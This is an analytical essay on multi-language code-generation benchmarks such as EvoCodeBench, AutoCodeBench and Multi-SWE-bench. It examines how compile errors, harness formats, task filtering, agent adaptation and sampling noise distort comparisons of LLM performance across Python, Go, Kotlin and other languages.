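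GPT-5.2 ranks first in Python, C++, Java and Go but third in Kotlin, behind Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. If the result holds up, a team that chose a model for Kotlin by its Python or Java score would have picked the wrong one.

### Compile errors

The evidence about Kotlin is much more consistent for compile errors than for scores. This table leaves out DeepSeek, whose results have a separate problem, and Python. Every model has zero compile errors in Python because LeetCode reports Python syntax errors as runtime errors.

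| Model | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **7** | **12** | **37** | **66** |

All six models have more compile errors in Kotlin than in C++ or Java. Altogether, 11% of their Kotlin programs don't compile, compared with 2% in Java. For three of the models this barely affects the Kotlin score, because they make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

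Compile errors account for 17 of GPT-5.2's 22 failures in Kotlin. Of the 83 Kotlin programs that compile, 78 (94%) pass, compared with 91 of 99 (92%) in Java. So once GPT-5.2's Kotlin compiles, it is about as likely to be correct as its Java. Grok's pass rates among programs that compile are also similar, at 79% in Kotlin and 77% in Java. Gemini 3 Flash's are 82% in Kotlin and 86% in Java, so compile errors explain only part of its drop in Kotlin.

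These percentages may overstate Kotlin's performance. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, which are more likely to contain a compile error. If the 17 programs that failed to compile were mostly for hard problems, the other 83 were for easier problems on average, and some of the 17 would have given wrong answers even if they had compiled. Results for each problem would show whether the compile failures were mostly on hard problems.

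The Go results cast doubt on another claim by Zhang and colleagues, that coding errors such as these, rather than poor algorithms, are the main reason Claude Opus and the two Gemini models trail GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro solves 17 fewer problems than GPT-5.2, with ten more wrong answers but only four more compile errors. Claude Opus solves six fewer than GPT-5.2 despite having no compile errors.

### A compile error that may not be the model's fault

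One of the Kotlin programs printed in the paper finds the quickest route through a grid of rooms. The algorithm is suitable, but LeetCode rejected the program because of its first line. Changing the import solved the problem:

```
Rejected    import java.util.PriorityQueue
Accepted    import java.util.*
```

Both lines are ordinary Kotlin and make the same priority queue available. The error message lists `PriorityQueue` as an ambiguous name, with references to lines 1 and −23. A negative line number must refer to code that LeetCode puts above the submission, so the program's import evidently clashed with one of LeetCode's. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a language-specific syntax error, but the rejected line would compile in a normal Kotlin project.

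Priority queues are common in problems about shortest paths and scheduling, so the same clash could have caused many of the 66 Kotlin compile errors. The paper doesn't sort the errors by cause. If the clash caused most of GPT-5.2's 17 errors, its low score reflects LeetCode more than Kotlin. Compiling the rejected programs outside LeetCode would show whether that is the case.

Some evidence counts against this harmless explanation. The same judge compiled every model's code, yet Claude Opus had only five compile errors and Grok had 22. Claude Opus may have been trained on more Kotlin written for LeetCode, or it may just write better Kotlin. Grok also had 16 compile errors in Go, where this clash doesn't arise.

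### DeepSeek's missing programs

DeepSeek V3.2's scores are a poor measure of its programming ability because 35 to 53 of its attempts in each language ended in a response error and never reached LeetCode. The other six models had at most five response errors in any language.

Moumoula and colleagues found that the same model solved 64.5% of a different set of LeetCode problems in Kotlin, compared with 7% here. Their problems may have been easier, and their system let the model plan its answer and repair the test harness, but these advantages are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

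The response format is a more likely cause. EvoCodeBench requires the program to be in its own field of a structured reply, and its harness rejects a reply that doesn't follow the format exactly. Rua and colleagues use a more lenient harness for PerfArena, which could accept a correct program that EvoCodeBench's harness would reject.

Formatting trouble might also explain DeepSeek's compile errors (30 in C++, 47 in Java and 39 in Go). If the structured reply is in JSON, as it is in the revision experiment, the model has to put a backslash before every double quotation mark inside the program and write line breaks as `\n`. A mistake can make the reply unreadable or damage the program. In Python, the same damage would show up as runtime errors, and DeepSeek has 23 of those. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't print any failed replies.

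A short output limit is another possibility. The limit is 65,536 tokens in the main text but 16,384 in the appendix. With the lower limit, a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before finishing the program.

Zhang and colleagues treat the response errors as a weakness in following instructions. That is reasonable, because software that calls a model often needs a fixed format, but this weakness has little to do with Go or Kotlin. Some of the counts must also be wrong, because DeepSeek's outcomes add up to 104 in Python and 95 in C++. It is best to leave DeepSeek out when using EvoCodeBench to compare languages.

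Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has surprisingly low scores, but for a different reason. Between 36 and 42 of its programs in each language exceeded the time limit. C++ is much faster than Python, but more programs exceeded the limit in C++ (42) than in Python (37), so slow algorithms must be the main cause, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. As a result, the model's scores are poor in all five languages and differ by only three points.

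### Comparison with human programmers

For each accepted program, LeetCode reports the percentage of people's submissions that the program beats on running time and on memory. Zhang and colleagues average these percentages to compare models with people. On average, GPT-5.2's accepted programs ran faster than 68% of submissions in Python, 72% in C++, 66% in Java, 75% in Go and 88% in Kotlin.

These results do not show that GPT-5.2 is best at Kotlin, because the people who submit Kotlin programs are a different group from those who submit Python, and there may be very few of them. The corrected Kotlin program for the grid of rooms beat 33.33% of Kotlin submissions on time and 16.67% on memory. These figures are two sixths and one sixth, which would be consistent with LeetCode having only six submissions for comparison. Another Kotlin program beat 100% on time and 66.67% on memory.

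The averages also exclude every problem that the model failed. DeepSeek solved only 11 problems in C++, but its programs ran faster than 73% of submissions, the highest figure for any model in that language. Those 11 problems were probably easy, with short, fast solutions.

LeetCode's timings are also unreliable. When Rua and colleagues submitted each program five times, the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and 8.5 times the fastest in the worst case. Memory readings were much steadier, with a typical ratio of 1.05.

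These figures compare the efficiency of accepted programs, some of which may also have been written by AI. They do not measure how many of the 100 problems a human programmer would have solved.

A similar problem affects the average number of tests passed, which Zhang and colleagues use to judge how close failed programs came to succeeding. DeepSeek's average in Kotlin is 794, the highest in the benchmark, although it solved only seven problems in that language. The average evidently excludes programs that never ran, so it doesn't reflect compile errors.

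### Revising programs after a verdict

Zhang and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash up to three chances to revise each program. When LeetCode rejected a program, the model received the verdict and details of the failure, such as the compiler's message for a compile error, or the failed test's input and expected output for a wrong answer. The model then explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version.

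| Gemini 3 Flash | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 79 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 75 |
| With revisions | 87 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 |
| Gain | 8 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 20 |

Kotlin gained the most from revision, starting 7 points below the average of Python, C++ and Java and finishing level with it. But the range across all five languages grew from 9 points to 12, because Python gained only 8 points and ended up well behind the rest.

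All eight of Gemini 3 Flash's Kotlin compile errors disappeared, which accounts for less than half of the 20-point gain. The rest came from six fewer wrong answers, four fewer timeouts and response errors, one fewer runtime error and one fewer program that exceeded the time limit.

Python's small gain is harder to explain. Wrong answers fell from 14 to 9 in Python but from 10 to 1 in C++, although the problems and the type of feedback were the same. By the end, the model failed only one problem in C++, so it had clearly found the right algorithms for at least 12 of the 13 problems it still failed in Python. Chance may have played a part, since there was apparently only one run.

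The revised scores aren't comparable with pass@1 because the model had up to four attempts at each problem, which would have raised its score even without feedback. A fairer comparison would give the model four independent attempts without feedback, which would show how much the feedback helped. The feedback also revealed some of the hidden tests and their answers. In real work, a programmer's tools would supply the compiler's message but not the expected answer to an unknown test.

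A one-attempt score therefore probably overstates how much trouble Kotlin causes for a coding agent that can run a compiler. But the experiment tested only one model, which was not the one with the largest drop. Nobody has shown whether GPT-5.2 could fix its 17 compile errors as easily.

The revised programs were also faster, by 8% in Python and by 20% to 46% in the other languages, but these gains are less convincing. Under one of the paper's two stopping rules, the model stops revising as soon as LeetCode accepts a program. Under the other, it keeps revising an accepted program until it beats 65% of submissions on both time and memory, and the system keeps the version ranked best for speed. The printed examples include revisions of accepted programs. Because LeetCode's timings vary so much, picking the best of several versions would make the programs look faster even if none of the changes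 helped.

### Newer models on PerfArena

All seven models in EvoCodeBench now have successors. PerfArena, a study Rua and colleagues completed in November 2026, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It used the same 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and PHP. It didn't include Go or Kotlin, so it can't show whether newer models still have trouble with Kotlin.

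Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the tasks, and the weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, solved 88.5%. With 13 models and 99 problems, there are 1,287 pairs of a model and a problem. Rua and colleagues checked whether the verdict for each pair was the same in all seven languages:

| Verdicts across seven languages | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in all seven | 1,148 | 89.2% |
| Passed in one to six | 133 | 10.3% |
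| Failed in all seven | 6 | 0.5% |

Verdict consistency is therefore 89.7%. Rua and colleagues conclude that a model usually solves a problem "in every language or in none". Models did usually solve a problem in every language, but they rarely failed in all of them. Of the 139 pairs with at least one failure, only 6 failed in all seven languages. The other 133 failed in fewer than two languages on average.

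Most of the consistency comes from the high scores. If each model's failures had been spread randomly across problems and languages, about 81% of pairs would still have passed in every language. The actual figure is eight points higher because failures tend to occur on the same hard problems. All six pairs that failed in every language involved problems that LeetCode rates as hard, and five of the six involved GPT-5.4 mini.

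Rejection rates differed little between languages. LeetCode rejected 2.6% of the TypeScript programs and 4.2% of the C++ programs, with the other five languages in between. All seven were among the eight most used languages on GitHub in 2025, so the small gap between them is weak evidence about languages with less code.

The choice of problems may also have made the models look more stable. Rua and colleagues wanted to compare program speed, so they chose problems where accepted Python solutions varied greatly in speed. They say the solutions to these public problems are almost certainly in the models' training data, which would help in every language. EvoCodeBench tried to avoid this by using recent problems, which could be one reason for its larger differences.

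Results were less consistent on a second set of tasks, ten complete programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, which compares the speed of languages. Only 77 of the 130 pairs (59.2%) had the same verdict in all seven languages. The models also solved fewer of these tasks, 80.8% on average compared with 96.8% on LeetCode, which leaves more room for verdicts to differ between languages.

These tasks aren't equally hard in every language either. One program calculates 10,000 digits of pi, which requires very large whole numbers. Python has them built in, while C++ needs a separate library or extra code. A model can fail such a task in C++ and pass it in Python without being any worse at C++ in general. With only ten tasks, one or two like this can change the result considerably.

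### What one sample per cell can't show

Rua and colleagues had each model write one program for each combination of problem and language. At least 11 of the 13 models sample their answers with some randomness, so when one of them solves a problem in Python but fails it in Java, the difference may be due to the language or to chance.

Chance alone could have produced all of PerfArena's mixed results on LeetCode. Suppose that language makes no difference, and that a model always solves 86.5% of the problems, always fails 0.5%, and has an 80% chance of solving each of the remaining 13% in any given language. The probability of seven successes on one of those remaining problems is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so nearly four fifths of them would have mixed results. That is 10.3% of all problems, the same share that Rua and colleagues found. The overall failure rate would be 3.1%, close to the actual rate of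 3.2%.

These figures don't rule out an effect of language. The models might always fail certain problems in C++ and always pass them in Python, which would fit the figures equally well. It would take more than one program per cell to distinguish this from general unreliability, and ten would make it easy. On such a problem, a model that was merely unreliable would fail about two times out of ten in every language, while a model that couldn't solve the problem in C++ would fail all ten times in C++ and never in Python.

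EvoCodeBench has the same limitation. An average over 100 problems can still reveal a large drop like GPT-5.2's, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But a single attempt at a problem can't show whether GPT-5.2 is unable to write Kotlin that compiles for it or only fails occasionally.

Generating more programs would not cost much. All the LeetCode programs for PerfArena's 13 models cost $105 to generate, so ten programs per cell would cost roughly $1,050. Adding Go and Kotlin with one program per cell would cost about $30. The main difficulty would be judging all the programs, because LeetCode limits how quickly researchers can submit them.

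## Benchmarks with separate tasks for each language

LeetCode problems work in many languages because they don't rely on features specific to any one language. They therefore leave out much of what Go and Kotlin programmers do. A benchmark with separate tasks for each language can cover language-specific features, but its scores are hard to compare across languages.

### What translated problems leave out

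Go programs often run functions concurrently as goroutines, which pass data to each other through channels. Kotlin distinguishes `String`, which always holds text, from `String?`, which may be null, and its compiler rejects `name.length` if `name` could be null. Problems translated from HumanEval rarely need either feature, so a model could use both badly and still score well on them.

According to *CONCUR* (2026), existing code benchmarks mostly test sequential code, which does one thing at a time. *CONCUR* has 43 problems based on a concurrency textbook. Ordinary tests are unreliable for concurrent programs because a bug may appear only when parts of the program run in a particular order.

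Translation can also produce tasks that make little sense in the new language. *Kotlin ML Pack* (2024) describes a Kotlin version of HumanEval in which many function signatures used the type `Any`. Kotlin can't sort an array of `Any` because the type doesn't define how to compare items. *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) reports similar faults in Swift. One translated MBPP problem requires converting an array of any length to a tuple, which is impossible because Swift tuples have a fixed length.

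Such mismatches may matter less than one might expect. Cassano and colleagues grouped the HumanEval problems by the Python types they use and found that the types had no significant effect on scores across languages. Models did well on tuple problems in JavaScript, for example, even though JavaScript has no tuples. But this only tests the effect of lacking a Python feature, so it can't show how well models use features that Python doesn't have.

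Petrukha and colleagues had a Swift engineer write 28 new problems, such as comparing version numbers and building a cache with a size limit. They tested 44 models, all now old:

| Model | HumanEval (Python) | SwiftEval (Swift) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 17.5% |

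The small Qwen model scores 20 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval but 41 points lower on SwiftEval, so anyone choosing a model for Swift by its HumanEval score would have been misled. Petrukha and colleagues attribute the reversal to language-specific features and suspect that some models had memorised HumanEval. Small models may also be worse at Swift. Running the same models on correctly translated HumanEval problems in Swift would help to separate these possible causes.

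The scores are also less precise than they appear. GPT-4o's printed margin of error, ±2.6 points, is what you get by treating its 560 programs as independent, but they are 20 attempts at each of 28 problems. If the 20 attempts at each problem either all passed or all failed, the margin would be nearly ±12 points. The largest drops are still far too big to be explained by this imprecision.

### McEval

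*McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early large benchmark of this kind, covering 40 languages, including Go, Kotlin and even HTML and Markdown. Ten software developers wrote the problems, solutions and tests, and rated each problem easy, medium or hard. At least two annotators worked on each sample, and three volunteers then checked the benchmark and corrected errors.

McEval has 16,031 samples, but in only 2,007 of them, about 50 per language, does a model write a program from a description. In another 2,007 it explains code, and in the remaining 12,017 it fills in missing parts. Chai and colleagues say the problems don't come from HumanEval or MBPP, but one of their printed examples, a Rust function that separates groups of parentheses, is a HumanEval problem with almost the same wording.

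The main result is now dated. GPT-4o had the highest average on the generation tasks, at 65.2%, and most open models scored far lower. Chai and colleagues describe the two GPT-4 models as leading by a substantial margin, but the open DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 64.6%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 63.4%.

GPT-4o solved 90% of the tasks in Haskell, 84% in Kotlin, 76% in Python, 62% in Go and 58% in C++. The tasks differ between languages, so it may have scored higher in Haskell than in Python because the Haskell tasks were easier. A score of 80% on 50 tasks also has a margin of error of about 11 points.

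Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, provide a useful check. They took McEval's 385 hard tasks and removed those without tests, 87 duplicates that appeared in more than one language, and those too specific to their original language. They translated the remaining 227 into nine languages and ran each model ten times. Here are GPT-4o's scores in the seven languages that both benchmarks cover:

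| | Python | Java | Haskell | Julia | R | Racket | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEval, separate tasks | 76.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Same hard tasks | 77.7% | 59.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 32.3% | 65.4% |

GPT-4o's Haskell score goes from 14 points above its Python score to 24 points below it in the second row. Bad Haskell translations can't explain most of this, because another model, o3-mini, solved 84% of the same tasks in Haskell and 89% in Python. The second row is still the better guide to how GPT-4o's Haskell and Python compare, though it contains only hard tasks, which could widen some gaps.

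For this comparison, Giagnorio and colleagues dropped 36 tasks (a number calculated by subtraction) as too specific to one language, even though testing language-specific features is the main reason to write separate tasks for each language.

### How AutoCodeBench generates its tasks

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so Tencent's Hunyuan team automated the work. *AutoCodeBench* has 3,920 tasks in 20 languages, with 184 to 200 in each. A smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite, has 57 to 106 per language. The pipeline works backwards from a solution to a problem:

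1. **Start from real code.** The team takes code from a collection of educational GitHub files. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites each piece as a self-contained solution, which has to run in a sandbox.
2. **Write test inputs.** DeepSeek-V3 writes up to three simple public inputs and at least seven private ones, including edge cases.
3. **Run the solution.** The sandbox runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs. DeepSeek-V3 combines inputs and outputs into test functions, and the solution has to pass them.
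4. **Write the problem.** DeepSeek-V3 describes the task, including the names and formats the tests expect, without giving hints about the solution.
5. **Filter.** A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts each problem ten times, and the team discards any problem it solves every time. DeepSeek-R1 then looks for tests that don't match their problem. Finally, the team samples across categories to keep the tasks varied.

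When the expected outputs come from running the solution, a model doesn't have to predict them, but any bug in the solution can make them wrong. If the solution wrongly treats 1 as prime, the tests will too, and a correct program will fail unless the problem statement describes the mistake.

Six annotators checked tasks in six languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that left out a class name the tests required.

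The team used the full pipeline only for Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. For the other 14 languages, it translated leftover tasks from those six. The Kotlin tasks, for example, come from Java, so they probably don't test features such as null safety. They also aren't the same tasks as the ones in the Java set, so the Kotlin and Java scores aren't comparable.

### How the filter can reverse a language gap

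*AutoCodeBench* compares four popular languages (Python, C++, Java and C#) with four that it calls low-resource (Racket, Shell, Elixir and TypeScript). Raihan and colleagues, however, put Shell and TypeScript in their high tier. The leading models' averages ranged from 50.4% to 53.8% in the popular languages and from 45.3% to 62.0% in the low-resource ones. Claude Opus 4 had the highest average in both groups, and it scored 8 points higher in the low-resource group, which is supposedly harder.

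The team attributes this to the filter working less well in rare languages. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is good at Python, so it solved many of the easy Python problems ten times out of ten, and the team discarded them. It is weaker in a language like Racket, where it would fail some easy problems at least once. Those problems stayed in the benchmark, and stronger models could solve them.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a gap. Suppose there are 100 equally difficult problems in each language, and a strong model solves every problem that the filter removes:

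| | Python | Racket |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Solved by the strong model | 70 | 60 |
| Removed by the filter | 40 | 5 |
| Problems left | 60 | 95 |
| Of these, solved by the strong model | 30 | 55 |
| Final score | 50% | 58% |

The strong model's Python score goes from 10 points above its Racket score to 8 points below it, although the model's ability hasn't changed. A weak model that solved 45 of the original problems in Python and 10 in Racket, including all those removed, would end up with 8% and 5%, so its gap would shrink from 35 points to 3.

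The real filter removed 25.1% of the Python problems. In a sample from the six directly built languages, it lowered the average scores of five models by 18 to 23 points. If it removed hardly any Racket problems, Racket scores would have kept an advantage of about that size.

But the filter may not be the only cause. These are some of the scores on the full benchmark, with the two Claude models in reasoning mode:

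| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40.3% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 37.2% | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2% | 46.8% | 52.7% | 41.9% | 71.5% | 81.8% |
| o3 (high effort) | 40.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 18.9% | 12.9% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Solved by any tested model | 63.3% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% | 97.5% |

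DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an older and weaker relative of the model used as the filter, solves nearly half the tasks in Kotlin and Elixir. The filter model's weakness in rare languages is therefore unlikely to be the only reason these tasks remained after filtering. Tasks were removed only if the model solved them in all ten attempts, which may have left many easy ones in. The translated tasks may also have been easier to begin with, or had more lenient tests. The number of tasks removed in each language and the scores before filtering would help to settle this.

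AutoCodeBench-Lite shows how much the choice of tasks affects the score gaps between languages. Starting from the full benchmark's tasks, the team discarded those with fewer than two passes across all the models, then kept the ones with the fewest passes. Compared with the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4's score rises to 56.9% in Python but falls to 65.6% in Elixir, so Elixir's lead shrinks from 40 points to 9. Kotlin's lead over Python shrinks from 32 points to 15.

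The difficulty labels have the same defect. The team calls a problem hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite never solved it in ten attempts. An easy problem can therefore count as hard if it is in a language the model writes badly, so comparing only "hard" problems wouldn't make scores comparable across languages.

### Weak models and small gaps

A weak model can look stable even without a filter. In *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on MultiOOP, a same-problem benchmark of 267 tasks about classes and inheritance, translated from Python into C++, Java, C#, PHP and JavaScript. They dropped another 164 Python tasks, partly because some languages don't support features such as inheriting from several classes.

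The weakest models' scores varied least across languages. Llama3-8b's pass@1 ranged from 0.02% in Java to 2.4% in Python, while GPT-4o mini's ranged from 17.0% to 58.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may have learned more universal structures, but scores this close to zero have little room to vary in absolute terms. Llama3-8b's Python score was still about 120 times its Java score.

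GPT-4o mini scored 52% to 59% in Python, PHP and JavaScript, but 17% to 23% in C++, Java and C#, which require declared types. Some of this difference may come from the benchmark. Its task descriptions are in ordinary language and don't give a full signature, so a Java program might accept a list where the tests supply an array, and fail to compile even though its algorithm is correct.

Wang and colleagues also report a stricter score that requires the class and function names to match the description. With this requirement, GPT-4o mini's score falls from 57.6% to 4.4% in PHP, but only from 58.9% to 48.1% in Python. The model's PHP programs work about as often as its Python programs, so its low strict score in PHP reflects naming, or the software that checks the names, more than its ability to write PHP.

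### Comparing models and comparing languages

Separate tasks are good for ranking models within one language, because every model gets the same problems. On AutoCodeBench's Go tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 beats o3 by 20 points, far more than chance would explain. On the Python tasks, o3 leads by almost 4 points. So o3 does worse on these Go tasks than its Python score would suggest, either because it is weaker at Go or because it habitually does something in its answers that the test harness rejects.

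Filtering can also change these rankings, though apparently not by much. Among the five models the Tencent team tracked through the pipeline, the only change was that o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3 for third place.

Separate tasks can't show whether a model is better at Kotlin than at Python, however many of them there are.

One fix is to add anchor problems, which are the same in every language, alongside the separate tasks. If a model does equally well on the anchors in Python and Go but scores 20 points lower on the separate Go tasks than on the separate Python tasks, those Go tasks are probably harder for the model. Any filter should keep or remove an anchor problem in all languages at once.

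Human difficulty ratings are another option. For *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), experts used language-neutral pseudocode to sort 80 problems into four difficulty levels before anyone tested a model, so a model's weakness in one language could not affect the ratings. *Beyond Pass Rate* reports acceptance rates for human submissions to its LeetCode problems. These rates average 57.5% and also don't depend on the tested models. However, acceptance rates from different languages would also reflect who uses each language.

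Neither repair works as well for tasks about a language's own features. A problem about goroutines has no exact Python equivalent to serve as an anchor, and pseudocode would leave out much of what makes it difficult. Experienced Go and Python programmers could attempt the tasks in their own language, and their success rates and times would give a rough common scale of difficulty if the two groups were similarly skilled.

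## Multi-language tasks in real software repositories

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing projects, where new code has to fit with thousands of lines of old code. Benchmarks made from such projects almost always have separate tasks for each language, because a bug in a Go project has no equivalent in Kotlin. Their scores therefore depend on the project, its tests and the agent that runs the model as well as on the language, and these effects are hard to separate.

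### From a pull request to a task

The usual format for these tasks comes from SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023 with 2,294 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 Python libraries. The model gets an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and it produces a patch, a list of changes to the code. The harness then applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

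SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people have checked. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.4% for an early system based on GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0% for that model.

Zan and colleagues, at ByteDance, extended the format to Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. (The results that Stanford AIMS Lab publishes are for this benchmark.) The work took about a year and had five steps:

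1. **Choose projects.** Each project needed more than 500 stars on GitHub, at least six months of active maintenance, automated tests and a latest version that builds.
2. **Collect pull requests.** The team kept those that the project had merged, that were linked to an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. **Recreate the environment.** For each pull request, the team worked out which compiler, libraries and settings the project needed at that time and packed them into a Docker image, a self-contained system that runs the same way on any machine. They repaired failed builds where they could and discarded the rest.
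4. **Run the tests three times.** The first run used the original code, the second added the developers' new tests, and the third added the fix as well. This left 2,456 pull requests from 39 projects.
5. **Check by hand.** Two annotators read each issue, judged whether the description was clear and the tests adequate, and estimated how long a programmer would need to fix it. There were 68 annotators in all, each with at least two years' experience in the language. They kept 1,632 issues.

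In the published version, Zan and colleagues report a total of 2,132 tasks in eight languages, including the 500 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified. The eight languages do not include Kotlin.

The fourth step checks that the tests can detect the bug. Here is an invented example, in which a command-line tool crashes when it has nothing to list:

| Test | Original code | New tests added | New tests and fix added |
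|---|---|---|---|
| Lists three items | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Lists no items | Doesn't exist yet | Failed | Passed |

The second test fails before the fix and passes after it, so this pull request can become a task. If the fix had broken the first test, the team would have discarded the pull request.

Compiled languages complicate the check. If the new test calls a function that the fix introduces, then before the fix is applied, only that test fails in Python, but in Go none of the tests in the package compile, so none of them produce a result.

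Zan and colleagues record tests that produce no result as "none", separately from failures. Their stated rule requires at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. But the 55 tasks from nlohmann/json, a C++ library, average 0.0 such tests and 42.9 tests that had no result before the fix. The harness must therefore have counted "no result" as a failure. That is sensible, but it weakens the check in C++, because a test unrelated to the bug also counts if it is in a program that didn't compile.

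### What each new language costs

Every language needs its own commands to build a project and run its tests. Xu and colleagues list the ones they used for SWE-Compass, including these:

```
Python    pytest -q
C++       cmake --build . && ctest -j1
Java      mvn -B -DskipTests=false test
Go        go test ./...
```

Their list has no entry for Kotlin.

Each tool also formats its results differently, so the harness needs a separate parser for each tool's log. By default, `go test` reports on whole packages and doesn't name the individual tests that passed. `ctest` can report a program with hundreds of checks as a single test.

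The Java test counts in Multi-SWE-bench look like the result of a misread log. In six of the nine Java projects, the reported number of tests that pass both with and without the fix averages exactly 2.0. One of the six is Google's Gson, a mature library with 48,000 lines of code, so the harness is probably counting something other than individual tests.

Dependency versions cause trouble in every language. A fix from 2018 may need the compiler and libraries of 2018, some of which may no longer be available for download. C++ adds a further difficulty because projects often rely on libraries installed on the system, without a standard file that lists their versions.

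Agents designed for Python also need to be adapted to other languages. Zan and colleagues adapted three of them, Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and found that OpenHands turned tabs into spaces when it read out a patch, which made the patch impossible to apply. Python code is normally indented with spaces and Go code with tabs, so this bug could go unnoticed for years in Python but ruin most patches in Go. With SWE-agent, compiled files left over from C and C++ builds could get into the patch and also make it impossible to apply.

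They fixed both problems, but the adapted agents are still not equal to the originals. Agentless normally generates several patches and uses tests to pick one. The adapted version skips this step because it was too cumbersome to set up in every language. If the Python scores come from the original version, as Stanford AIMS Lab's data suggest, Python benefited from an extra step. The adapted version also couldn't handle some TypeScript projects because their file lists were too long for the model to read.

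### Scores on Multi-SWE-bench

Zan and colleagues tested nine models, all of which now have much stronger successors. The results are still useful for comparing languages because few later studies publish a score for each one. These are the percentages of issues that two of the models resolved with each agent:

| Model and agent | Python | C++ | Java | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agentless | 44.6% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
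| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 45.8% | 11.6% | 23.4% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 52.2% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Agentless | 41.0% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, SWE-agent | 4.2% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, OpenHands | 27.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Claude's Python scores are about two to three times its Java scores and seven to nine times its Go scores. Zan and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly beyond Python. They name harder tasks, agents designed for Python, and the complexity of the languages as possible causes.

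The choice of agent clearly affects a model's scores across languages. DeepSeek-V3 scores 34 points higher in Python than in Java with Agentless, but 7.5 points lower with SWE-agent. The model and the issues are the same, so neither gap measures DeepSeek-V3's ability in the two languages. Claude's TypeScript score also differs fivefold between SWE-agent and OpenHands.

Difficulty can be checked, up to a point, with the annotators' time estimates. Zan and colleagues call an issue easy if a programmer would need at most 15 minutes, medium if up to an hour, and hard if longer. Only 9% of the Python issues are hard, compared with 28% in Java, 31% in Go and 33% in C++. This table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands at each level, along with the average size of the developers' own fixes for easy issues:

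| | Python | C++ | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy issues resolved | 71.6% | 32.1% | 48.1% | 11.3% |
| Medium issues resolved | 44.8% | 15.3% | 23.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard issues resolved | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Lines changed in an easy fix | 5.0 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| Files changed in an easy fix | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If the Python set had the same mix of easy, medium and hard issues as the Go set, Claude's Python score would be 43.1% instead of 52.2%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for only 9 of the 45 points between Claude's Python and Go scores.

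But issues with the same difficulty label still differ between languages. An easy Go fix changes five times as many lines as an easy Python fix and usually spans several files. Models did much worse on fixes that involve more than one file, in every language. So the effect of difficulty is probably larger than 9 points, though nobody has measured it.

In some languages, most of the tasks also come from a single project. Of the 428 Go tasks, 397 are from GitHub's command-line tool, so the Go score depends almost entirely on how a model does on that project, and a model that is good at Go in general could still score badly. The same is true to a lesser degree of JavaScript, where 272 of the 356 tasks are from the web framework Svelte, and TypeScript, where 174 of the 224 are from a library of interface components.

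Zan and colleagues attribute the low JavaScript and TypeScript scores to event-driven, asynchronous programming. Simpler explanations for the JavaScript scores are that two thirds of the JavaScript issues are hard and that most come from the Svelte repository.

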